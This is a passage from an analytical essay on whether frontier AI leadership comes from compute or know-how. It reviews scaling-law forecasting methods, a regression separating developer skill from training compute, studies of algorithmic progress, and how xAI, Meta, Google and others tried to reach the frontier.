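Small models need a wide search because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations would find a near-best one about 28 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 73 per cent at the larger. Reaching 73 per cent at the smaller size would take sixteen tries. This matters because a scaling law needs well-tuned models at several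 sizes. An engineer used to large models, where more settings work well, could easily underestimate how much work the small ones need.

Tuning well takes know-how, and a team without it may waste a lot of money on experiments that are larger than they need to be. But that know-how is now published, and the small runs are cheap. One run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

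Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old question about where to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before each block of computation. They reached the same answer with models no larger than 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. However, they already knew what the answer should be, and one of their analyses disagreed with it. When they let each design have its own value of ε, the loss that remains at unlimited scale, the rejected design appeared to become better at sizes beyond those they had tested. They gave this result little weight because small models provide very little information about ε. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but had wildly different values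 of ε, and forecasts depend more on ε the further they extrapolate.

Going from 34 to 268 million parameters is an eightfold increase, or about 64 times the compute if the data grows in proportion. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 had to span at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute. Cheap experiments can help a newcomer choose between designs, but the newcomer would also need to train larger models before it could trust a forecast across an increase that large.

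The method also fails when the training data changes. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses match, which lets a researcher compare designs by loss alone. Loss alone is not enough to compare models trained on different data. Choosing the data is a large part of what developers do, and low-compute tuning runs reveal little about it.

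### Letting a model read the solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a way to compare training data using little compute. They had a model read a worked solution instead of solving the problem itself, and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example whether the next token was among its top five predictions. A model too weak to find a solution may still be able to follow one. The researchers combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 proxy metrics from a single reading. Stronger language models wrote the solutions, though people could have written them.

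The test of training data used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 collections of text would be better for training a model of 1 billion. With the best metric, about 1/100,000 of the larger model's training compute was enough to order more than 85 per cent of the pairs of collections correctly. Comparing the small models' benchmark scores took more than a tenth of the larger model's compute to do as well. A newcomer could clearly use this method, but the larger model's scores came from fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and nobody has yet shown that the method picks the best data for hard reasoning.

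For reasoning, Patel and colleagues instead ranked 18 existing models. They fitted a combination of the proxies on four difficult benchmarks and tested it on two others, repeating this for every pair. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

They then used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The table gives the errors in percentage points for four of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

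| Benchmark | Forecast from proxy | Forecast from loss | Forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had less than half the average error, but it was the best of the three on only five benchmarks, and it was the worst on ARC Easy. A developer that cared about a particular ability could not have known in advance which forecast to believe. All of these forecasts were for a single model, later in the same run. Patel and colleagues call it an open question whether the fits would carry over to a larger model, which a developer needs to know when planning its next one.

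### Forecasting a single training run

An ability can appear at different times in training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each run would develop the kind of copying that Baherwani and colleagues studied. This copying needs two attention heads, and the one that attends to the previous token forms first, so it can serve as an early sign of the ability.

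Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the seed. The median warning came 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of training, and models with earlier warnings acquired the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was practically under way. Without changing the rule, Howe then applied it to ten runs of a wider network and ten in a new artificial language. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in all ten runs of the wider network and nine of those in the new language.

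Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms in these models. But in a language designed to make looking at the previous token useful for another reason, it raised one in all ten of the blocked runs. Howe removed these by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters, more than doubled the length of the warning, so 975 steps is not a constant either. Over 80 runs, the warning typically came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, and nobody has explained why.

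These experiments are careful, but Howe ran them alone on one graphics card and registered the predictions in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party. The first 30 models all acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster who always guessed step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps. Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. Most capabilities that people worry about have no known precursor, and a frontier developer has one run of each model and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. If those obstacles were overcome, the method would favour the developer, because only someone who can look inside the model during training would receive the warning.

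### What public records can tell an outsider

Outsiders without their own series of models can learn from other people's, without paying for a large set of training runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the public records of many open training runs to predict how benchmark scores will develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.04 per cent, 38 per cent lower than that of a widely used formula, and it ranked competing configurations correctly 75.6 per cent of the time. But the records come from a public collection whose largest models have about a billion parameters, so they offer little direct evidence about frontier models.

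In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied finished models, most of them from public leaderboards. They used about 5,000 existing sets of scores and evaluated more than 2,000 further models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate how the 98th-percentile score rises with pretraining compute. The curves give a rough estimate of the scores that good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the estimates are 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems.

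They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This share reflects how many models beat the curve, not by how much. A flat line that ignored compute did only moderately worse, missing the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. On mathematics, newer models kept beating the old curve, as people found better ways to train models of the same size.

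An outsider who knew how much compute a newcomer had used could use these curves to judge whether its model is good for its budget. The curves are less useful for forecasting the next frontier model, because Zhang and colleagues tested them only at amounts of compute that earlier models had covered. Models before post-training scored well below the curve on mathematics and instruction-following, but they were already close to it on a test of broad knowledge. So the abilities that the curves predict least well are the ones that depend most on a developer's post-training methods, about which outsiders usually know little.

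### The developer's own ladder

Unlike an outsider, a frontier developer has a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that it has trained on the same data in the same way. This lets the developer keep the token ratio fixed, record the probabilities of wrong answers, and check whether a law holds for its own data before relying on it.

Developers outside the frontier can also build a ladder of smaller models to predict a larger one. Marin, a project that develops models in the open, trained a ladder called Delphi. *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, and took 300 times less compute than training that model. Marin also uses the ladder to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, of which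 it uses 16 billion at a time, the team registered a loss of 2.252 before launch. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the actual loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still a forecasting error. Both runs took about 10^23 FLOP, far less than a frontier model needs today.

Frontier developers have mostly not published how accurate their own forecasts are. In its 2026 account of the Muse Spark model, Meta describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and concluding that its new methods needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, to reach the same capabilities. This confirms that Meta uses small models to choose between methods, but it doesn't show how closely Meta's forecasts match outcomes. Meta also calls the gains from its reinforcement learning smooth and predictable. Knowing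 how to predict those gains would be valuable, since most public studies concern pretraining. The proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues, for instance, tracked post-training only up to about twice the compute used for the fit.

A newcomer with equal funds could build a ladder of smaller models while it prepared its first large model, and could then forecast that model roughly as Marin did. It would still know little about a rival's next model, because its ladder would be trained on different data. An outside evaluator has the same problem unless the developer shares its results. With a table of the smaller models' losses, scores and compute, the evaluator could make its own forecast before the large run finished, without the developer handing over any models.

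## Statistical studies that separate know-how from computing power

A newcomer that correctly forecasts its first large model's performance may still find that a rival got more out of the same training compute. Outsiders can estimate the size of these differences from published scores. With the compute, release date and developer of several hundred models, a researcher can work out how fast scores rise with compute, and then check whether some developers' models score above the trend.

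Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt to separate know-how from computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 that had scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They define "secret sauce" as whatever lets one developer systematically score higher than others with the same compute, which could be private data, fine-tuning methods, engineering skill or a stronger model to learn from.

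### How the regression divides a score

They fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions that a model gets right, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which are zero at 50 per cent. On this scale a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 90 to 93, which makes sense if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

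On the right-hand side, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The slope β is the gain from ten times more compute. The period effect δ has one value for each of three periods of nine months to a year, and represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect ν has a separate value for each of ten companies or model families: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. The other developers form three groups by the average compute of their models, and ν is zero for the group with the least. The model effect ε is the remaining variation, which covers everything specific to one model.

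Effects in log-odds are hard to picture, so Mertens and colleagues convert them into compute factors. They ask by what number M a small developer would have to multiply its compute to gain as much as the developer effect is worth. That requires β × log₁₀(M) = ν, so

M = 10^(ν/β)

They also used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, because the factors overlap. Suppose compute alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, the developer alone explains 30 per cent, and both together explain 50 per cent. Compute adds 40 points if the researcher puts it in first but only 20 if it goes in second, so its Shapley share is the average, 30. The developer's share is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20. The shares add up to 50, but the method splits the overlap equally. If skilled developers also tend to have more compute, the result cannot show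 which was responsible.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and the model effect accounted for 47 per cent. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent. They put the developer's share at 14 to 18 per cent in their introduction but at 14 to 34 per cent in their results. The lower range comes from the two samples that mix small and large models. The higher figures come from splitting the 122 models into halves by training compute. Compute varies less within each half, so it explains less, and the developer's share can grow even if no developer is more skilled.

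### How much compute each advantage is worth

Using ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. The table uses this slope to show how each advantage would change the score of a model that would otherwise get 30 per cent.

| Difference | Compute factor | Added log-odds | A score of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek against small developers | 2.3 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Last period against the first | 7.5 | 0.69 | 46% |
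| 90th against 10th percentile of model effects | 41 | 1.27 | 60% |
| Microsoft against small developers | 60.5 | 1.41 | 64% |
| Growth in the top model's compute | 5,000 | 2.92 | 89% |

To check the Microsoft row, we multiply the base-10 logarithm of 60.5, which is 1.78, by 0.79 to get 1.41. A score of 30 per cent means odds of 0.43. Adding 1.41 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.1, to 1.75, which corresponds to a score of 64 per cent.

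The middle row is perhaps the most surprising, because even after the effects of compute, period and developer are removed, the same company can produce one model that is 41 times as efficient as another. Some of this spread will come from specialisation, since a model tuned for conversation may do badly on an exam, and some may be luck. The spread also includes any know-how that a company gained or lost during the period, because the regression has only one fixed effect for each developer.

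The figure for shared progress is uncertain and varies widely between samples. In the sample of major developers, the published coefficients imply a factor of about 2.2, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Among the larger half of those models, they imply a factor of about 51. In the full sample, shared progress stopped after the second period.

### The best model and the smallest adequate one

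The top model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2 per cent. The top model of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, which would have been enough on its own to produce the whole rise. It attributes another +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to the difference between the two developers. The model effect subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

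Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounted for 77 per cent of the first top model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as a baseline, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce the reported shares with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, but a baseline of 10^20 would give about 69 and 85 per cent. Compute is the largest component either way, but the breakdown of the improvement from the first model to the second is more informative because it needs no baseline.

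The slope is a more serious uncertainty. It was 0.79 across models of all sizes, but only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. At 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would add about 1.7 to the log-odds, roughly two-thirds of the actual rise, and know-how would have to explain much of the rest.

The results are very different for small models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model with the least compute that scored at least 15 per cent. Among major developers, the compute required fell about fifty-fold, from that of Google's Flan UL2 to that of Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The developer effect and shared progress contributed about equally. When the researchers included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, so the result depends heavily on a few unusually efficient models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies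 a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the same capability required 16 to 60 times less compute each year. Estimates that follow the most efficient model at each date rest on few data points, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, mentions one of 30,000 times a year.

### What the developer effect contains

Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest developer effects and were almost level, followed by 01.AI, a Chinese start-up. If the developer effect measured what people usually mean by understanding AI, one would expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. OpenAI's compute factor was about 10, but with the slope held fixed, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.2 to about 550. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise, so the study is least informative about the companies whose know-how people most want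 to measure.

The ranking of developers also changes with model size. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest effects, and Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek shrank from about 26-fold to about 1.3-fold. This half has only 61 models, and the gaps between leading companies are small compared with their margins of error. Still, the factor of 60.5 does not measure Microsoft's advantage in building frontier models.

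OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not disclose their training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates of parameters and tokens from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. If the estimates for one company were all ten times too high, its compute factor would be ten times too low. Random errors would also flatten the slope, which may be one reason it is lower among large models.

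The researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 models. GPT-4.5 dropped out, and DeepSeek-V3 became the top model. Compute remained the largest contributor to the improvement, but the parts in that table do not add up to its total, so the individual figures deserve little weight.

Another complication is that c counts only a model's own training. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, the resulting gain is counted as the developer's skill, although much of the work went into the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's compute. On its own, a reduction of that size would give a compute factor of more than 30. Ho's essay also mentions Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of what synthetic text can do. Training on such text may explain much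 of Microsoft's position, and a newcomer with access to a strong enough teacher could probably get similar gains without rediscovering Microsoft's methods.

The regression's compute variable, c, also leaves out compute used for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute needed to develop each. Among those that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled every year. Suppose two companies train final models of the same size, but one has spent ten times as much on trial runs beforehand. Its model will probably be better, and the regression will count that advantage as part of the developer effect, even though it came from money and time.

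The choice of companies also introduces bias. Most of the ten major developers qualified by having at least one model with a corrected score above 30 per cent. The researchers added OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because their models were well known and performed well. A study that selects companies partly for high scores will tend to find that they outscore others with the same compute, even if some were merely lucky. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent gave similar results, which is reassuring, but none of these companies tried hard and failed.

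The developer effects changed little when the researchers used finer time periods or transformed the scores differently. They also tested MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where compute's contribution to the top score was 75 per cent at first and 73 per cent later. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The developer also mattered somewhat more on this benchmark. This fits the work of Zhang and colleagues, whose curve held up on MMLU-Pro but not in mathematics. A broad exam like MMLU-Pro probably gives a lower estimate of know-how than a reasoning benchmark would.

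### Why compute might not have been enough

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in frontier AI without better access to compute. Their data support this, since the highest-scoring models used far more compute than the rest. But the data cannot show that anyone with the same compute could have built those models, because the sample contains only models that were finished, released and tested. It would leave out a company that spent as much as OpenAI and got nothing worth releasing, as well as the abandoned runs of the companies that succeeded.

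The regression also cannot detect know-how that all the developers share. Suppose every company in the sample knows how to stop a large training run from collapsing, and this raises every score by 2 points of log-odds. The constant β₀ then goes up by 2, and the slope and the developer effects stay the same. A newcomer without this knowledge would do much worse than the regression predicts from its compute.

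The small developers at the zero point are also a poor stand-in for a newcomer. The 770 leaderboard models for which the researchers had training data are built on only 211 base models, and the researchers assign each adapted model its base model's training-token count. Many small developers must have started with a model that a larger company had already trained. The compute factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek therefore compares it partly with developers who borrowed the know-how of Meta or Alibaba, so it does not show how DeepSeek would compare with a company starting from nothing.

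Know-how may also make more compute usable. Larger training runs can become unstable, exhaust the chips' memory or become impossibly slow. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a set of training experiments from September 2026, argues that much of the research on model design has gone into removing such obstacles, and that this mattered more than saving compute. If so, a 5,000-fold increase in compute depended partly on engineering, yet the regression attributes the whole gain to compute.

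A related difficulty is that developers choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if part of the quality of a developer's methods is hidden, and the choice of compute depends on that quality, a regression will mix their effects together. If ten times more compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds, for example, but companies make their largest runs only after finding methods that add another 0.3, a researcher who cannot observe the methods will measure a slope of 0.8. The bias can also go the other way, if companies with efficient methods choose to use less compute.

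Whitfill's objection was to an earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated how fast the compute needed for a given result falls over time. Ho now calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The objection applies less to the study by Mertens and colleagues, because the developer effect accounts for any advantage that a company has in all its models, though not for one it gained shortly before its largest run.

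### Gains that grow with scale

The regression has a single slope, so it treats a developer's know-how as multiplying compute by the same factor in small and huge models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which relies on experiments instead of a regression, found evidence that for some of the most important improvements, the factor varies with model size. It shares an author, Neil Thompson, with the regression paper.

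Gundlach and colleagues started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models with and without each one. Most inventions made the models less than twice as efficient. A modern transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times, but the gains overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

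The missing gains appeared when the researchers trained larger models, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, because the transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases.

A small difference in exponents can produce a large gain in efficiency. Suppose that the loss above its minimum is proportional to c^(−0.08) for an old design and c^(−0.10) for a new one, where c is the computing budget, and that the two are equally good at some starting budget. If the old design then gets C times the starting budget, the new one can match it with only C^0.8 times the starting budget, so it is C^0.2 times as efficient. That is a factor of 10 when C is 100,000 and a factor of 100 when C is ten billion.

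Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Correcting the imbalance between parameters and data that had left early models under-trained contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total (unrelated to the 88 per cent for GPT-4.5).

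Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude without a measurement. The LSTMs may also have been badly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling them, and they admit that better hyperparameters could reduce the gap or even change how it grows. Lourie and colleagues' experience with small models is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

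If the result is roughly right, a newcomer in the equal-funds test could use both of the largest improvements from the first day, because they are public, and with equal compute it would get the full benefit. But someone with a small budget would get much less. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

Recognising the next such improvement is harder. An invention that makes a great difference at full scale may look minor or even harmful in a small test, so a company that runs only small tests might discard it. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research concluding that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. An established developer already has the results of its large tests, while a newcomer would need time to repeat them.

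Gains that grow with scale also make it difficult to state how fast the field is progressing, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern transformers. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A newcomer would begin with the best published design, so the enormous gains since 2012 are a very poor guide to how far behind it would be.

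Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their own data by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope was steeper in later periods, as expected if new methods worked better at scale, but the difference was well within the margin of error. They had too few models to test whether some developers have steeper slopes than others. Know-how that made a developer's slope steeper would be particularly important, because that developer would gain more from every increase in compute.

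### Data and network design

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, which developers guard closely. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* fills some of this gap. The researchers combined publicly known model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and replacing the 2019 design and training method with those from 2025 helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

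A developer that is good at choosing training text could have a substantial advantage even if its network design is ordinary. The researchers warn, however, that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Aggressive filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same passages many times.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is more sceptical about data quality. He studied a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on fixed text as quickly as possible. By comparing the contest records with the original GPT-2, he estimated that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held constant. He thinks that better text of the same quantity helped only as much as a two- to fourfold increase in compute over a similar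 period. He attributes the rest of the apparent gain from data to using more text and repeating it less often.

The contest does not support the idea that most improvements grow with scale. Gains were similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger for the smaller models, perhaps because some of the tricks work only in models that small. But the contestants were improving an existing transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues had found that the gains from most changes of that kind do not depend on scale.

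These studies all used public methods and public text. They show that both can make a large difference, and the gains they measured are now available to anyone. Because no outsider has been able to run the same tests on a frontier developer's private methods or text, the studies cannot show how much better those are.

### Post-training

The estimates leave out most of what frontier developers have learned about reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning. When they included the ten models, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Their sample ends in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

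Know-how seems to have mattered more since then. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models need more compute each time someone uses them. Neither finding distinguishes between developers. Researchers would need to know how much compute each company used for post-training to compare them, and according to Epoch AI there is not enough public data to establish even the general trend.

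## Whether well-funded companies reached the frontier

Regressions on published scores leave out any company that spent heavily and produced nothing worth releasing. Company histories can fill part of that gap, since several of the world's richest companies have now tried to reach the frontier. If capital were enough, companies with similar money and chips should have got similar results. Comparing them is a rough natural experiment at best, because each company also chose when to start, how hard to try and whom to put in charge.

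### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His eleven co-founders included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the company started with experienced people. xAI released its first model in November 2023. In the company's own tests, the model did better than GPT-3.5 and worse than GPT-4.

In 2024 xAI took about four months to build a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the model immediately ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than twenty times its estimate for GPT-4.

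A rough calculation shows how much this depended on capital. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would take about 133 days to train Grok 3, and 10,000 chips would take more than three and a half years. Ordinary engineering skill could not have enabled a company with 10,000 chips to finish the same run by early 2025.

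Still, xAI may have used extra compute to make up for what it did not know. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) remarks in passing that Grok 3 and its successor were probably inefficient for their size. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI needed three times as much compute as the most skilled developer. That developer could then have achieved with about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP what took xAI 4.6 × 10^26. In that case, xAI reached the frontier without matching the leaders' know-how because it could afford the extra compute. But Epoch AI gives no calculation to support its remark.

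By February 2026, half of the twelve founders had gone, including one who went to OpenAI in 2024 and another who left in August 2025 to start an investment firm.

### Meta

Meta had more chips than almost anyone. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. It also had a strong research group. In July 2024 it came close to the leaders with Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

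Meta's next models, released as Llama 4 in April 2025, disappointed many of the people who tried them. One of them, Maverick, had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower, which is also a reason to be cautious about Grok 3's first place. Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, with 288 billion parameters in use at a time. If Behemoth trained on the 30 trillion tokens that Meta reported for Llama 4, its training compute was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula c = 6 × p × d. Meta postponed it, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

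Meta fell behind within a year despite having plenty of money, chips and recent experience. It had lost some of that experience in 2023, when two of the researchers behind the first LLaMA left to help found the French developer Mistral. But Meta's choices about design and deadlines may have mattered as much.

Zuckerberg responded by hiring people from other companies. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI still treated the result of the "big hiring spree" as an open question. Meta released Muse Spark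 the next day and had released version 1.3 by September.

Meta claims a more than tenfold saving in compute over Maverick, which suggests that the new staff brought know-how with them, but three things weaken that inference. The whole field had a year to improve, and Meta could use whatever its rivals had published. Maverick was a weak model to compare with. Meta also nearly doubled its capital spending, from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, so the new team had far more computing power for experiments than the old one.

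In the summer of 2026, *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a column in the newsletter Big Technology, described Google, Meta and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, as helping to crowd the frontier. It suggested that there might be five to seven companies at the top instead of one or two, although OpenAI and Anthropic still had a narrow lead. The column was about business strategy and wasn't based on measurements, but few people would have put Meta among the top companies a year earlier.

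### Google

Google had both money and knowledge and still fell behind, which suggests that neither is enough. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, it designed its own AI chips, and it had trained PaLM by the spring of 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard's promotional material contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

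The following April, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The merged group released the first Gemini models in December 2023. In August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT came out, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena.

Caution about releasing chatbots and rivalry between research groups are more likely reasons for this lag than ignorance of how to train a large model. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and founded Character.AI. Google rehired him in August 2024 as part of a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini. Google did lack the record OpenAI had from late 2022 of what millions of people asked a chatbot and where it failed them. No one outside the two companies can say how valuable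 that record was.

Google still had setbacks after it recovered. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and announced Gemini 4 instead. A company may drop a model because training went badly, because it worries about safety, or because a better model is nearly ready, so the decision alone is weak evidence about know-how.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Three other companies could have paid for a frontier model and mostly bought access to someone else's.

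Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and got rights to use its models. Until October 2025, their agreement also kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. In August 2025, Microsoft released a preview of its own large language model. The model was trained on about 15,000 H100s and entered Chatbot Arena in thirteenth place. Microsoft's efficient small models gave it a high developer effect in the regressions but had not made it a frontier developer, though it had little reason to become one for most of the period.

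Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and also introduced its own Nova models in December 2024, promoting them largely on price and speed. Apple, which spent far less on data centres than Meta or Google, delayed its improved Siri assistant in 2025 and lost the head of its foundation-model team to Meta. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini.

These companies are weak evidence that money alone cannot produce a frontier model, because none of them made an all-out attempt to build one. Their choices could equally be explained by the difficulty of building a frontier model from scratch, even with ample funding, or by the lower cost of renting one.

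### Hiring a team

xAI and Meta both tried to get know-how by hiring people who already had it. The usual way is to make offers to one researcher at a time, but companies have also taken whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a start-up called Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection had just announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the compute. If that was true, the start-up had the know-how but could not make a business of it, which is roughly the opposite of Meta's problem. Amazon made a similar deal for the founders of another start-up, Adept, a few months later.

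Hiring a team makes sense if Raffel is right that much of the know-how lies in combining the work of different groups. Twenty people who have built a model together can answer each other's questions and probably know which of their old employer's practices mattered.

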